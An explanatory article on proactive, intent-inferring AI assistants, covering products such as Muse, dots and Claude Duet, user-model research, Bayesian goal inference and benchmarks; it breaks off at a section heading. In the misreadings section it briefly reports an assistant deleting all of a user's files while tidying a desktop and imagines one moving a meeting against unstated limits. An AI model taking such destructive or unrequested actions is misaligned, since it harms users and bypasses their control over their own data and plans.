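# Intent-based AI assistants: acting on inferred goals within limited permissions

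## What intent-based assistants are and how they differ from prompting

An intent-based AI assistant is a program that works out what result a person wants and chooses the steps to reach it. It does this with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and carries out the steps through connections to mail, calendars, files and websites. Some of these assistants are also proactive, which means they use information they have about a person to infer what useful work that person would want done, then do it or offer to do it without an explicit request. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released such an assistant between early September and late October 2026.

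An intent-based assistant can competently do something nobody wanted. Its makers limit the actions it can take, and the hard design question is how much safety those limits provide when the assistant has misunderstood its user.

### Commands, prompts and inferred intent

With most software, the person plans the task and the computer carries out one command at a time. Someone who has to be in Chicago next month opens an airline's website, picks dates, compares fares and clicks to buy. With a prompt, which is a request typed or spoken to a language model, the person leaves the planning to the software. They ask for a trip to Chicago, and the program works out which sites to visit and in what order. The person still has to state the goal, however loosely, whereas an intent-based assistant infers it. For example, the assistant reads an email in which the person agrees to speak at a Chicago conference,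 concludes that they will need a flight, and starts comparing fares before anyone has mentioned travel.

An inferred goal is what the assistant concludes the person wants, as opposed to what the person has said. The assistant infers it from accumulated context, which is everything it has stored or can look up about the person, such as past chats, mail, calendar entries and observed behaviour. It uses this context to build a user model, a summary of the person's goals, preferences and circumstances. Someone who wrote a prompt can reread it and compare it with the outcome, but there may be no written request to check when the assistant inferred the goal.

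There is no sharp line between prompting and inference, because any prompt short enough to be convenient has gaps that the software fills with guesses. A standing request relies on inference even more. A person who asks an assistant to look out for apartments says one sentence and gets weeks of activity, all of it dependent on the assistant's guesses about what that person would like. The newer change is in who starts the work. Isa Fulford, who helped develop OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users initiated every task that agent performed, and that a future one should do things without users having to ask.

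### Nielsen's account

In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen places this change in a longer history. Users of early batch systems submitted a whole job at once and waited for the result. Command-based systems, which include today's windows and icons, let the user and the computer take turns. In what Nielsen calls intent-based outcome specification, the user states the desired result and the system works out how to produce it. Nielsen first described this in May 2023 and considers it the first major interface shift in sixty years, larger than the move from typing commands to clicking on them.

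In Nielsen's account, an intent has at least three parts: the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a "delegation boundary" that defines what the system may do. A request to plan a Chicago trip is incomplete until it also specifies the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether the software may buy tickets or only prepare options. Commands hardly need a delegation boundary, since each click authorises one step. The boundary matters much more when an assistant infers the goal, because the assistant has then supplied the outcome itself, and probably most of the constraints. The person still sets the boundary in advance, in practice through action permissions, which are rules enforced outside the model that determine which actions the assistant may take and on what.

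The person's job also changes, from operating the software to supervising it. Older programs showed progress through steps the user had chosen. Nielsen argues that an intent-based program has to show how it has interpreted the user's intent, what it is doing about it and what it will do next. Mistakes also become harder to undo once the system has sent an email or booked a ticket. Nielsen mostly has in mind users who stated an outcome and then handed over the work. Supervision is harder when the assistant inferred the outcome, because the user may not know the task exists.

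Nielsen argues that software should infer goals because people have difficulty putting their needs into words, a problem he calls the articulation barrier. Writing a description takes more mental effort than reading one, and literacy researchers class about half the population of rich countries such as the United States and Germany as low-literacy users. Some goals, such as the shape of an object, cannot be put into words at all. Nielsen treats advice on "prompt engineering" as evidence that the text box is badly designed, since people should not have to learn special methods to get good results from it. His argument relies on general literacy figures, which do not measure how often people fail to get what they need from an assistant. Another part of the barrier hardly depends on literacy, because even people who write well will tire of restating their preferences, exceptions and tolerance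 for risk in every session. Nielsen therefore wants assistants to keep a model of the user that people can see, correct, temporarily override or delete.

Nielsen also proposes implicit intent inference, in which software would combine calendar events, screen contents, cursor hesitations and past routines to suggest likely intents for the user to confirm. In effect, the software would draft the prompt and the user would approve it. An assistant that acts first and reports afterwards therefore goes beyond this proposal. For jobs that run for hours, however, Nielsen argues in the same essay that the software should never guess the user's intent and should ask its clarifying questions at the start.

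People also may not always have a finished intent for an assistant to infer. In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, Nielsen discusses Google DeepMind research on advanced users with complex problems and concludes that people discover their goals by experimenting and refine them over time. If that is right, an assistant can't infer a goal from someone's mail before the person has formed it. This problem is greatest in open-ended work. Someone who has overlooked a rise in a bill, by contrast, probably already wants to avoid overpaying and only needs to be told about the increase.

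### Muse, dots and Claude Duet

The companies had a more commercial reason to make assistants proactive, which the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, calls the "blank page" problem. People come to an assistant with one idea, perhaps something a friend has tried, and then cannot think what else to ask for. Unlike the articulation barrier, this problem arises before users have a request to put into words. Siegler credits a startup called Instinct with seeing this early, because its assistant messaged users from the outset to tell them what it could do. Researchers have long studied when software should take the initiative. Siegler notes that the question also matters commercially, because users will switch off an assistant that messages them too often or whose suggestions reveal an uncomfortable amount of knowledge about them.

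Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software), which also holds the user's data. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it works across the apps people use daily and learns from their conversations. It usually starts from a goal the person shares, anything from sending an email to setting up a business. It then helps to develop a plan and advances the work on its own, opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) adds that Muse begins the job once the person has authorised it.

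Muse also does some work that is less closely tied to a particular request. It suggests ideas, and its Feed gives people something to respond to when they have nothing in mind. The Chinese news service 财联社 (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI助手“Dot”*, reports that it can extract important dates from email and add them to a family calendar. Usually, though, the person names the goal and Muse infers the smaller goals within it.

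OpenAI announced dots on September 29. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser, and that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. At first OpenAI offered dots only on its more expensive plans. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it. On December 2 OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan.

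According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot starts with what ChatGPT's memory already holds about the person, then learns how they like to work. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a dot could at first use only its own virtual computer and asked for access to other tools as tasks required them. The pace felt natural to Voorhees and made it easy to grow comfortable with allowing more. This is good design for winning consent, but it also means that a person can end up giving a dot broad access through a series of small grants, each made for a single task.

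A dot starts work when someone gives it a goal, and it can keep going between conversations until the person pauses it. It also starts work by itself. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as a dot that notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. The journalist Casey Newton briefly tested a dot on office work and was impressed, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The dot drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and declined a request for a radio appearance that clashed with Newton's schedule. Of these tasks, only the refusal would be awkward to take back, because someone outside has already received an answer.

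Anthropic introduced Claude Duet on October 21 as a research preview, an experimental version that the company hopes will help it learn how people use the product and how it fails. It is for professionals and small business owners. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, reported that it can use a person's apps, calendar and email, along with the memory already stored in the ordinary Claude app, and that it needs "no prompts or setup". It can start work in response to a message or on a schedule. Every morning it sends a brief on what matters most across the connected apps, drafts next steps, and then stays quiet until something needs the person's attention.

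Anthropic's *Claude Duet* illustrates this with the owner of a small chain of cafés. By the time the owner reads the morning brief, Duet has drafted refunds for a weekend's wrong delivery orders and used the owner's last two openings to build a 41-item checklist for a new Chicago café. It has also filled in the county's health permit form, leaving the owner to approve a $640 fee. After the owner pays, Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7. Duet inferred this step, which is sensible and very likely welcome. The exchange shows the owner approving the payment, but not choosing the dates or asking Duet to contact the county about an inspection.

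Most of these examples come from the companies, which chose cases where the inference succeeds, and the journalists' tests were brief. They are decent evidence of what the assistants can do, but poor evidence of how often they guess right. According to Dotson, Anthropic warns that Duet may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

### The working loop

The behaviour of all three products fits a five-step loop. In another of OpenAI's examples, which includes all five steps, a dot notices that a television someone bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less.

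1. **Gather context.** The assistant reads the sources open to it. Here it needs a record of the purchase and the current price.
2. **Infer a goal.** It concludes that the buyer would like the difference back, although the buyer has not said so.
3. **Decide whether to act.** It could go ahead, ask, or leave the matter alone. The dot does some harmless preparation and looks up the store's price-match policy.
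4. **Check permissions.** Software outside the model determines whether the assistant may take the action. All three companies reserve some actions for the person's approval, and in this example the dot may start the refund request only once the buyer agrees.
5. **Act and record the outcome.** The assistant sends the request and stores what happened. The record joins the accumulated context and is there to read the next time round.

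Real tasks don't always follow these steps neatly. An assistant may repeat the loop dozens of times within one job, and it may reach a permission check before it has settled on what the person wants. The order still matters because the check in step 4 applies to the action and takes the goal from step 2 as given. For example, a rule can determine whether a dot may file refund requests, but not whether this buyer wants a refund on this television.

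### Ana's assistant

Ana, an invented user, has an assistant that runs on this loop. It may read her calendar and mail, move or decline meetings, and send mail from her account. It may not pay for or delete anything. These powers are modest compared with those of the products above, and Newton's dot used much the same ones to turn down the radio show. Ana's calendar has a team call every Monday. She has missed it three weeks in a row and hasn't mentioned this to the assistant.

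## How an assistant infers a goal from what it knows about a person

Ana's assistant can see three missed calls but no explanation for them. To work out what she wants, it can draw on her mail, her calendar and whatever else it has kept about her. Most systems that attempt this work in four stages. They record what the person does, condense the record into a user model, retrieve the parts relevant to the current situation, and pass those parts to a language model, which proposes a goal. These stages are easiest to see in research systems, because their designers publish the prompts, the formulas and many of the failures.

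### What goes into the record

An assistant that remembers only its own chats knows only what a person has chosen to tell it. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) consider this far too narrow and present a system that can learn from almost anything a person does on a computer. When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then describes what changed on the screen and what the person was doing. Other components can collect notifications and mail. The result is a running text record of the person's day, which may include both an hour's work on a research paper and an ice cream recipe.

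Phones give a more structured record. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two months of Android activity from 91 people. Each entry contains a short description of the task, the time, the setting, the sequence of taps and swipes, and the screens the person saw. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on smart glasses and a phone. It uses video from the wearer's viewpoint, sound, movement and location, so it can show the next bus time as the wearer walks up to the stop. Running the camera continuously would drain the glasses' battery, so the lower-power sensors stay on and help determine when the camera should take a picture.

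Wider capture also picks up things that people would not want an assistant to keep. Shaikh and colleagues put a filter in front of their user model. For each new observation, a language model answers a few questions, such as what kind of data the observation contains, who would receive it and whether they should. The filter also uses what the system has already inferred about the person. For example, if someone has only discussed money with their spouse, it should block a bank password. Participants who checked 180 of the resulting statements about themselves still flagged seven as breaches of their privacy. In a later trial, one person objected that the filter had let sensitive topics through because they had discussed those topics with other people. The filter had misjudged this person's privacy preferences before the system began to infer goals.

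### Condensing the record into a user model

A general user model, as Shaikh and colleagues use the term, is a list of short statements about a person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system can record that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation is visible. It can also record something close to an inferred goal, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of 0.4, because this isn't stated on the screen.

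The language model first explains how the new observation relates to the person, then writes the statement and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The system rescales that rating to between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues ask for a rating because the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words tend to be overconfident. The model also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date. For example, a statement that someone is eating ice cream soon becomes irrelevant, while one that they are a doctoral student stays useful for years.

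New statements can revise old ones. In one of the paper's examples, the list already includes a statement that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, rated 6. The system then observes the user sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting and rates that statement 6 as well. The model merges the two into a new statement, that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and rates it 10. Contradictory evidence can lower a rating to zero, and searches then normally skip the statement, although it stays on the list. The user can read, edit and delete statements, as Nielsen thinks users should be able to.

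Shaikh and colleagues checked the statements with 18 people, each of whom gave the system 200 recent emails and then judged a sample of its conclusions. The participants marked 76% of the statements as accurate, and every statement with the top rating was correct. The system's Brier score was 0.17. This score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Shaikh and colleagues describe the result as well calibrated, meaning that the system's confidence matched how often it was right.

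For comparison, giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. In the second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. Its statements were accurate 79% of the time, but the Brier score was 0.28, while a constant confidence of 0.79 would have scored about 0.17. Most of the error came from confidence that was too low, which is the safer direction, and the ratings may still help to sort good statements from bad ones. But an assistant shouldn't treat a stated confidence of 0.4 as a 40% chance.

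Some user models mistakenly gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase, and one treated a phishing email as evidence of its recipient's interests. Several people found even accurate statements uncomfortable to read. One participant in the screen trial confirmed a statement that they were unhappy with their job, something a person might never type into a chat.

Lyu and colleagues build their user model from repeated behavior, separating preferences and routines from one-off wishes. They define a preference as a choice a person makes so regularly that they leave it out of their instructions, such as the app they always shop in. A routine is something a person does so regularly in the same circumstances that an assistant could suggest it without any instruction, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. For most of the 91 people in the study, one-off wishes were the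 most common type. Each person had on average about ten preference interactions and three to five routine ones, and some had no clear routine.

Lyu and colleagues' system, HIM-Agent, reviews new records daily and groups those in which similar wording went with a similar sequence of taps. To decide which groups are routines, it adds up how consistent their time and setting are, how many records they contain and how closely those records match. If a group's total passes a threshold, the system keeps its typical instruction, usual time and usual setting. When the researchers removed this filter and kept every group, the rate of unneeded suggestions rose from 49% to nearly 70%.

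A general user model could record that Ana seems to be avoiding the team call, a claim about her motives that may be false. HIM-Agent would probably record nothing, because it learns from what people do on a phone, and skipping a call produces no taps for it to group.

### Retrieving the relevant parts

After a few weeks a user model can contain far more than an assistant needs for any one decision. The general user model therefore searches its own list. It first ranks statements by the words they share with the query, giving rarer words more weight. It then marks down older statements, at the rate that the model estimated for each one, and statements that repeat what the search has already picked. Each candidate's score is

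score = ½ × relevance − ½ × similarity

where "similarity" means similarity to the closest statement already chosen. A language model then goes through the results and labels each one as identical, similar or unrelated to the query.

Retrieval mattered more for confidence than for accuracy. In the email study, 73% of statements were accurate without retrieval and 76% with it, but the Brier score without it was 0.36, about twice as bad. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that relevant emails often arrive far apart, so a system that looks back only at its latest statements misses older ones that should raise or lower its confidence.

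In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop assistant called Coco on top of general user models. Coco links each statement about the person to the observations that support it. At every step, it fetches the most recent observations and the statements most relevant to them, so the language model receives both what the person is doing now and what they are usually like. If Coco decides to help, the component that carries out the task can run further searches itself.

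Retrieving only part of a record can leave out something that matters, but it is worthwhile when the record is too long for the model to read in full. Shao and colleagues tested Coco's memory on questions about long conversation histories, with GPT-5.5 giving the answers. In one set, the conversations were short enough to fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, and the model got 94% right from the full text and 82% through Coco's memory. In another set, with much longer histories, the memory raised accuracy from 51% to 68%.

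Suppose Ana's inbox contains an email about a series of hospital visits. A search for words connected with the Monday team call will miss it, since the email mentions neither the team nor the call. A search by meaning might miss it too, because hospital visits and team meetings are not similar subjects. The visits and the calls fall on the same Mondays, so the assistant will find the email only if it looks for what else was happening on those days.

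### Proposing a goal

Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that turns statements into suggestions. When a new statement arrives, for example that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, Gumbo retrieves related ones. It may find that the user owns no suitable formal wear (confidence 0.6) and is on a budget (0.5). Gumbo puts these and the observations behind them into a prompt and asks a language model for five concrete suggestions, with a confidence for each. One might be to search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago.

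None of the retrieved statements mentions renting a suit. The language model infers that goal from its general knowledge of what people wear to weddings and how they save money. Earlier assistants rarely worked outside a narrow field because their designers had to collect separate training data for each kind of task. The drawback of the newer method is that the goal may reflect what people in general would want, so someone who would rather borrow a suit from a friend gets the same suggestion.

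Participants in the five-day trial rated 25% of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent. For one participant, Gumbo planned a schedule backwards from a moving date and accounted for the roommate and budget, although half of the conversation it observed was not in English. It also suggested things that people had already finished or were in the middle of doing. About 21% of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. All five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did, so their ratings may be generous.

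Before deciding whether to help, Coco's language model writes down what the person has just done, then their likely immediate goal, then a reason for helping or not helping. Shao and colleagues compared this with a version that produced only the yes-or-no decision. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when an assistant identifies most real needs and makes few unwanted offers. The full version scored higher in five of six comparisons, in one case by 0.48 to 0.30. Writing out the observation and the goal seems to improve the decision, and it also leaves a record that a person could check.

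Coco also learns from how people respond. In simulated tests with one model, F1 was 0.39 when Shao and colleagues supplied the exact description that the simulated user was following, and 0.48 when Coco instead adjusted its own instructions based on the user's reactions. This suggests that even a correct description of someone leaves out much of what an assistant needs. Ten people then used Coco for a week. It started with almost no information about them, and on the first day six of them received no suggestion they found helpful. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. That score counts a missed need only when someone asks for help that Coco had not offered, so it probably overstates how well Coco performed. It also measures whether people welcomed the help, which depends on timing as much as on the goal.

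### Weighing one goal against another

A rule from probability theory describes what all of this inference is trying to do:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that a person has a certain goal, given what they have done. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is how likely the goal was before anyone looked at the behaviour. P(behaviour | goal) is how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that goal. To get probabilities, the assistant multiplies these two terms for every goal it is considering, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

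Suppose Ana's assistant considers two explanations for her absences. Either she wants to leave the call for good, or she is temporarily unable to attend and wants to keep her place. People rarely drop a regular team meeting, so the assistant gives the first explanation a prior probability of 0.30 and the second 0.70. Someone who wants to leave will miss any given week's call with probability 0.9, and someone who is temporarily unable to attend will miss it with probability 0.5. The example and its numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any other numbers.

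| Evidence so far | Product for "wants to leave the call" | Product for "temporarily unable to attend" | Probability that she wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| One missed call | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Two missed calls | 0.243 | 0.175 | 0.58 |
| Three missed calls | 0.2187 | 0.0875 | 0.71 |
| Three missed calls and the hospital mail | 0.0044 | 0.0175 | 0.20 |

After three missed calls, the assistant has fairly good grounds for thinking that Ana wants to leave. Each missed call multiplies the odds that she does by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), so three multiply them by about 5.8 and bring the probability to 0.71. The assistant then finds an email about hospital visits. The probability of such an email is 0.02 if she wants to leave and 0.20 if she is temporarily unable to attend. Only the ratio between these two figures affects the result. The email divides the odds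 by ten, which more than cancels the effect of the missed calls and lowers the probability that she wants to leave to about 0.20. If the assistant's search misses the email, its estimate stays at 0.71.

The calculation treats each missed week as independent evidence, which is questionable. If Ana is in hospital for a month, a single cause explains all three absences, and the second and third add very little evidence. If someone who is temporarily unable to attend has a 0.5 chance of missing all three weeks, the probability that Ana wants to leave is only about 0.38 before the assistant sees the mail. An assistant that counts repeated behaviour as independent evidence will become confident too quickly.

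Assistants that use language models do not usually compute any of this. Shaikh and colleagues say that the way their model revises statements can be "loosely interpreted as Bayesian updates", meaning updates that follow this rule. In practice, the model reads the old and new statements and writes a fresh rating. The ice cream example shows how loose the resemblance is, since two moderately confident statements about recipes combined into a top rating for a broader claim about distraction. There was no prior and no estimate of how often people who are not distracted look at recipes. When Gumbo proposes a goal, it also asks the model for a new rating instead of multiplying the earlier ones. If the statements about the wedding (0.8) and the missing formal wear (0.6) were independent, for example, multiplying would give a probability of 0.48 that both are true.

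The rule is still useful for finding where an inference went wrong. The assistant may have started from a bad prior, misjudged how people with a certain goal behave, or left the right goal off its list of candidates, in which case the rule cannot identify it. The same behaviour also often fits several of the listed goals.

### Predicting the next action

A system can also skip the goal and predict what the person will do next. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for proactive robots, contrasts goal inference with methods that learn from the timing of past behaviour what someone tends to do, and then do it for them. Predicting actions takes less preparation. The goal-inference methods it discusses need a complete list of possible goals and a record of which goal lay behind each past action, and somebody has to produce those labels. But predicting actions also throws away the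 reasons for them. In mathematical terms, it averages over all the goals the person might have:

P(next action | record) = the sum, over all goals, of P(goal | record) × P(next action | goal)

In Ana's case, the probability that she will miss next Monday's call is about 0.79 before the assistant finds the hospital mail (0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.5) and 0.58 afterwards (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.5). The best guess is still that she will miss the call, although her more likely goal has changed. A system that copied the predicted action would decline the call in either case, which may be fine, but it would have no basis for choosing between removing her from the series and telling the team that she will be back.

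*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that identifying goals is useful even when the aim is prediction. The researchers collected two months of phone logs from 90 people, who had briefly noted what they were trying to do when they switched apps, and asked models to predict each person's next intention. A model further trained on this kind of data chose the right category of intention 50% of the time when given the person's earlier intentions, but only 8.5% of the time when given the raw sequence of actions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 34.5% to 12%. Some of the drop occurred because the raw sequences were very long. Even so, a list of intentions describes the same behaviour much more briefly and keeps most of the information needed for the prediction.

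### How often assistants get it right

Much of the current testing goes back to ProactiveBench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) introduced in *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded what people did with their keyboards, mice, clipboards and browsers, and drew 233 test events in coding, writing and daily life from these recordings. After each event, an assistant either proposes a task or stays silent. A separate model, which the researchers trained on human judgments, then predicts whether the person would have accepted.

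Lu and colleagues tested models from 2024 that are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models still tend to offer help people don't want. GPT-4o caught 98% of the real needs, but about 52% of its proposals were unwanted. When someone had only opened a code editor, the smaller GPT-4o-mini offered a beginner's guide to it. The best model, which the team had trained on simulated examples, reached an F1 of 66%. Results improved when a model could make three proposals and needed only one to be acceptable, and GPT-4o's unwanted share fell to 36%. Some improvement is expected with three chances, but the result also suggests that a model's first guess is often not its best.

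Lyu and colleagues tested whether months of a person's history help a model interpret vague instructions. They took real instructions, removed the personal details that the history could supply, and had models carry out the shortened versions. The models chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a swipe, about half the time with either version, but with the shortened one they more often got the details wrong, for example by opening the wrong app. On a score that penalises early mistakes most heavily, the model Qwen3-VL fell from 52.9 with the full instructions to 26.6 with the shortened ones. HIM-Agent's memory raised the score to 42.3, recovering about 60% of the drop.

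History helped less when there was no instruction. This part of the test had 215 moments when a person was about to follow a routine and 100 when they needed nothing. GPT-5.1 made a suggestion at 62 of those 100 moments, or 49 with HIM-Agent's memory. Most of the other models made one at more than 90. These rates are not comparable with ProactiveBench's, which are shares of proposals rather than of moments when the person needed nothing. Lyu and colleagues kept only preferences and routines that the history clearly supported, so everyday use, with its many one-off wishes, is presumably harder.

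Yan and colleagues' benchmark tests separately whether an assistant infers the right goal and whether it pursues that goal well. It contains 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. Most are synthetic, but all the test cases come from real users. In the first task, a model divides a stream of actions into stretches that each serve one intention, then describes each intention. After training on the benchmark, the best models found every boundary, but their descriptions averaged only about 0.5 for similarity to the true intention, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In 100 correctly divided cases that Yan and colleagues examined, most of the low-scoring descriptions were too general or left out details. If someone intended to order a Starbucks latte without ice, for example, "order a coffee" would be accurate but too vague for an assistant to order the right drink.

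Yan and colleagues then had models predict a person's intention from past actions and carry it out in an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. The best combination of models succeeded 22.7% of the time. When the researchers supplied the true intention instead, success rose to 47.6%. Wrong predictions therefore caused many of the failures, but the assistant still failed more than half the time when given the true intention. These were small models, and newer ones should be better at both predicting intentions and carrying them out.

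Of these tests, *π-BENCH* (2026) includes the most recent frontier models, and it covers longer professional work. A simulated user works with the assistant through 20 sessions in each of five roles (researcher, marketer, law trainee, pharmacist and financier), for a total of 100 multi-turn tasks. Each task opens with a short request that leaves out several things the user needs, such as a file format settled on in an earlier session. The assistant earns credit for a hidden need if it meets the need unprompted or asks a question that brings it out. Otherwise the simulated user eventually states the need and the assistant gets no credit. The proactivity score is the share of hidden needs that earn credit, and a separate completeness score is the share of checklist items the work satisfies.

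Nine models scored between 43.1 and 67.0 for proactivity, with GPT-5.4 the highest, and between 52.1 and 67.6 for completeness, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity score but scored 61.6 for completeness, because it did the work reasonably well once the user had spelled everything out. In tasks that involved handing over a legal matter, average completeness was 84.1 but average proactivity was only 38.1. The models could draft the document, but they often left it to the user to raise missing materials and follow-up actions.

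The proactivity score does not measure inference alone, since a well-aimed question scores as high as a correct guess. The ranking may also be biased, because GPT-5.4 came first for proactivity and also played the simulated user and graded the open-ended work. A large distortion is unlikely, since human experts and other models audited the judgments and disagreed with fewer than 4% of them.

Another experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers deleted the earlier sessions from groups of linked tasks and ran only the last one. Completeness fell by 2.5 points on average. Proactivity fell by 9.5, and GPT-5.4's proactivity score dropped from 78.5 to 64.9. Without the history, the models could still do most of the work, but the user had to explain more of it.

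## Why the inferred goal can be wrong

The estimate that Ana wants to leave the team call relied on assumptions about how often people with each goal miss a call, and her calendar could not provide those rates. She may instead want to attend but keep losing track of the time. If forgetful people miss as many calls as people who want to leave, even a hundred missed calls would not help the assistant tell which explanation is right.

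### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function gives a value to every action in every situation, and so represents what the person wants. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. In short:

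behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer complete knowledge of it, so that the observer can predict what the person would do in any situation. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour regardless.

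Some other ambiguities disappear with more observation. Someone who always takes the same train may like it or may have no alternative, and watching them in a city with more choices would help show which. More observation doesn't help distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes they make, because the observer in the proof has already seen every situation.

A wrong guess can lead to a much worse result for the person. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the value the best course of action would have produced for the person minus the value the assistant's course produced. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

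Preferring simple explanations, the usual response to a result like this, can favour useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to be at least about as long as a description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. Three useless explanations come very close to that minimum: the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, they want to do exactly what they do at each moment and are perfect at it, or they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. An explanation that a friend would recognise is longer, because it has to describe the person's aims and their particular weaknesses separately.

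We also cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If Ana's behaviour fits someone who values her team and is fairly good at acting on that, it fits equally well someone who wants to harm the team and is correspondingly bad at it. The two descriptions are about the same length. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

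People still understand one another fairly well. Someone who pays a late fee on a bill they could easily afford probably forgot it, and hardly anyone would conclude that they enjoy late fees. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs behind such judgments normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. An assistant that started from the same assumptions could rule out most of the absurd explanations.

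A language model has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from what people write about each other. When Shaikh and colleagues' system concluded that ice cream recipes distracted its user, it treated the browsing as a lapse rather than a preference, which the screenshots alone could not establish. So the theorem doesn't imply that assistants will usually be wrong, but it does imply that more data cannot replace assumptions. A longer record may only make an assistant with bad assumptions more confident. Even a direct answer counts as behaviour in this framework. It helps because people mostly mean what they say, which is a much safer assumption than any an assistant could make about attendance at meetings.

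### Common misreadings

An assistant can mistake a habit for something the user wants. Someone who answers work email at midnight every night may wish they didn't, but an assistant that learns from repetition might have draft replies ready at that hour, which makes the habit harder to break. Many inference methods assume that people usually choose what is best for them and that their mistakes are random, and so even out over time. Habits don't even out, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated poor choices cause such methods to give wrong results. HIM-Agent, the phone assistant that learns routines, has a similar weakness, because a routine the user regrets can be as consistent as one they like.

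An assistant can mistake a temporary circumstance for a lasting preference. Someone with a broken ankle takes taxis everywhere for six weeks, which is long enough to look like a pattern. Even if the assistant has the hospital's letter about the ankle, it will keep ordering taxis after the ankle heals unless it connects the letter with the taxis. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake about her absences.

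**The preference may have changed.** A person who asked for vegetarian restaurants two years ago may have started eating meat again without telling any software, so an inference that was once right would now be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues' user model estimates how quickly each statement about a user will go out of date, but that estimate reflects how long such preferences tend to last, so it can't show when a particular person changed their mind.

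**A wish from one setting applied in another.** Suppose a novelist asks for blunt criticism of a manuscript, and the assistant later writes a blunt reply to one of the novelist's anxious students. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for when models should disregard stored memories, uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences a response in another, where it is irrelevant. But some memories should carry over. A nut allergy that someone mentioned while discussing their health matters when the assistant orders lunch for a meeting. Restricting every memory to the area it came from would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

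**A goal without its unstated limits.** OpenAI (2025) gave an example in a version of its guidance that it has since replaced. A user asks the assistant to clean up their desktop, and it deletes all the files. The assistant correctly inferred that the user wanted a tidy desktop, but missed the condition that it keep the files. Asking the user to confirm the goal would not have helped, because they would have said yes. People seldom mention such conditions, and may not think of them until something breaks one. This can also happen when nobody has made a request. An assistant may correctly infer that someone wants a quiet Thursday to write, then move a meeting that a colleague has already rescheduled twice.

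### When the assistant's own actions enter the record

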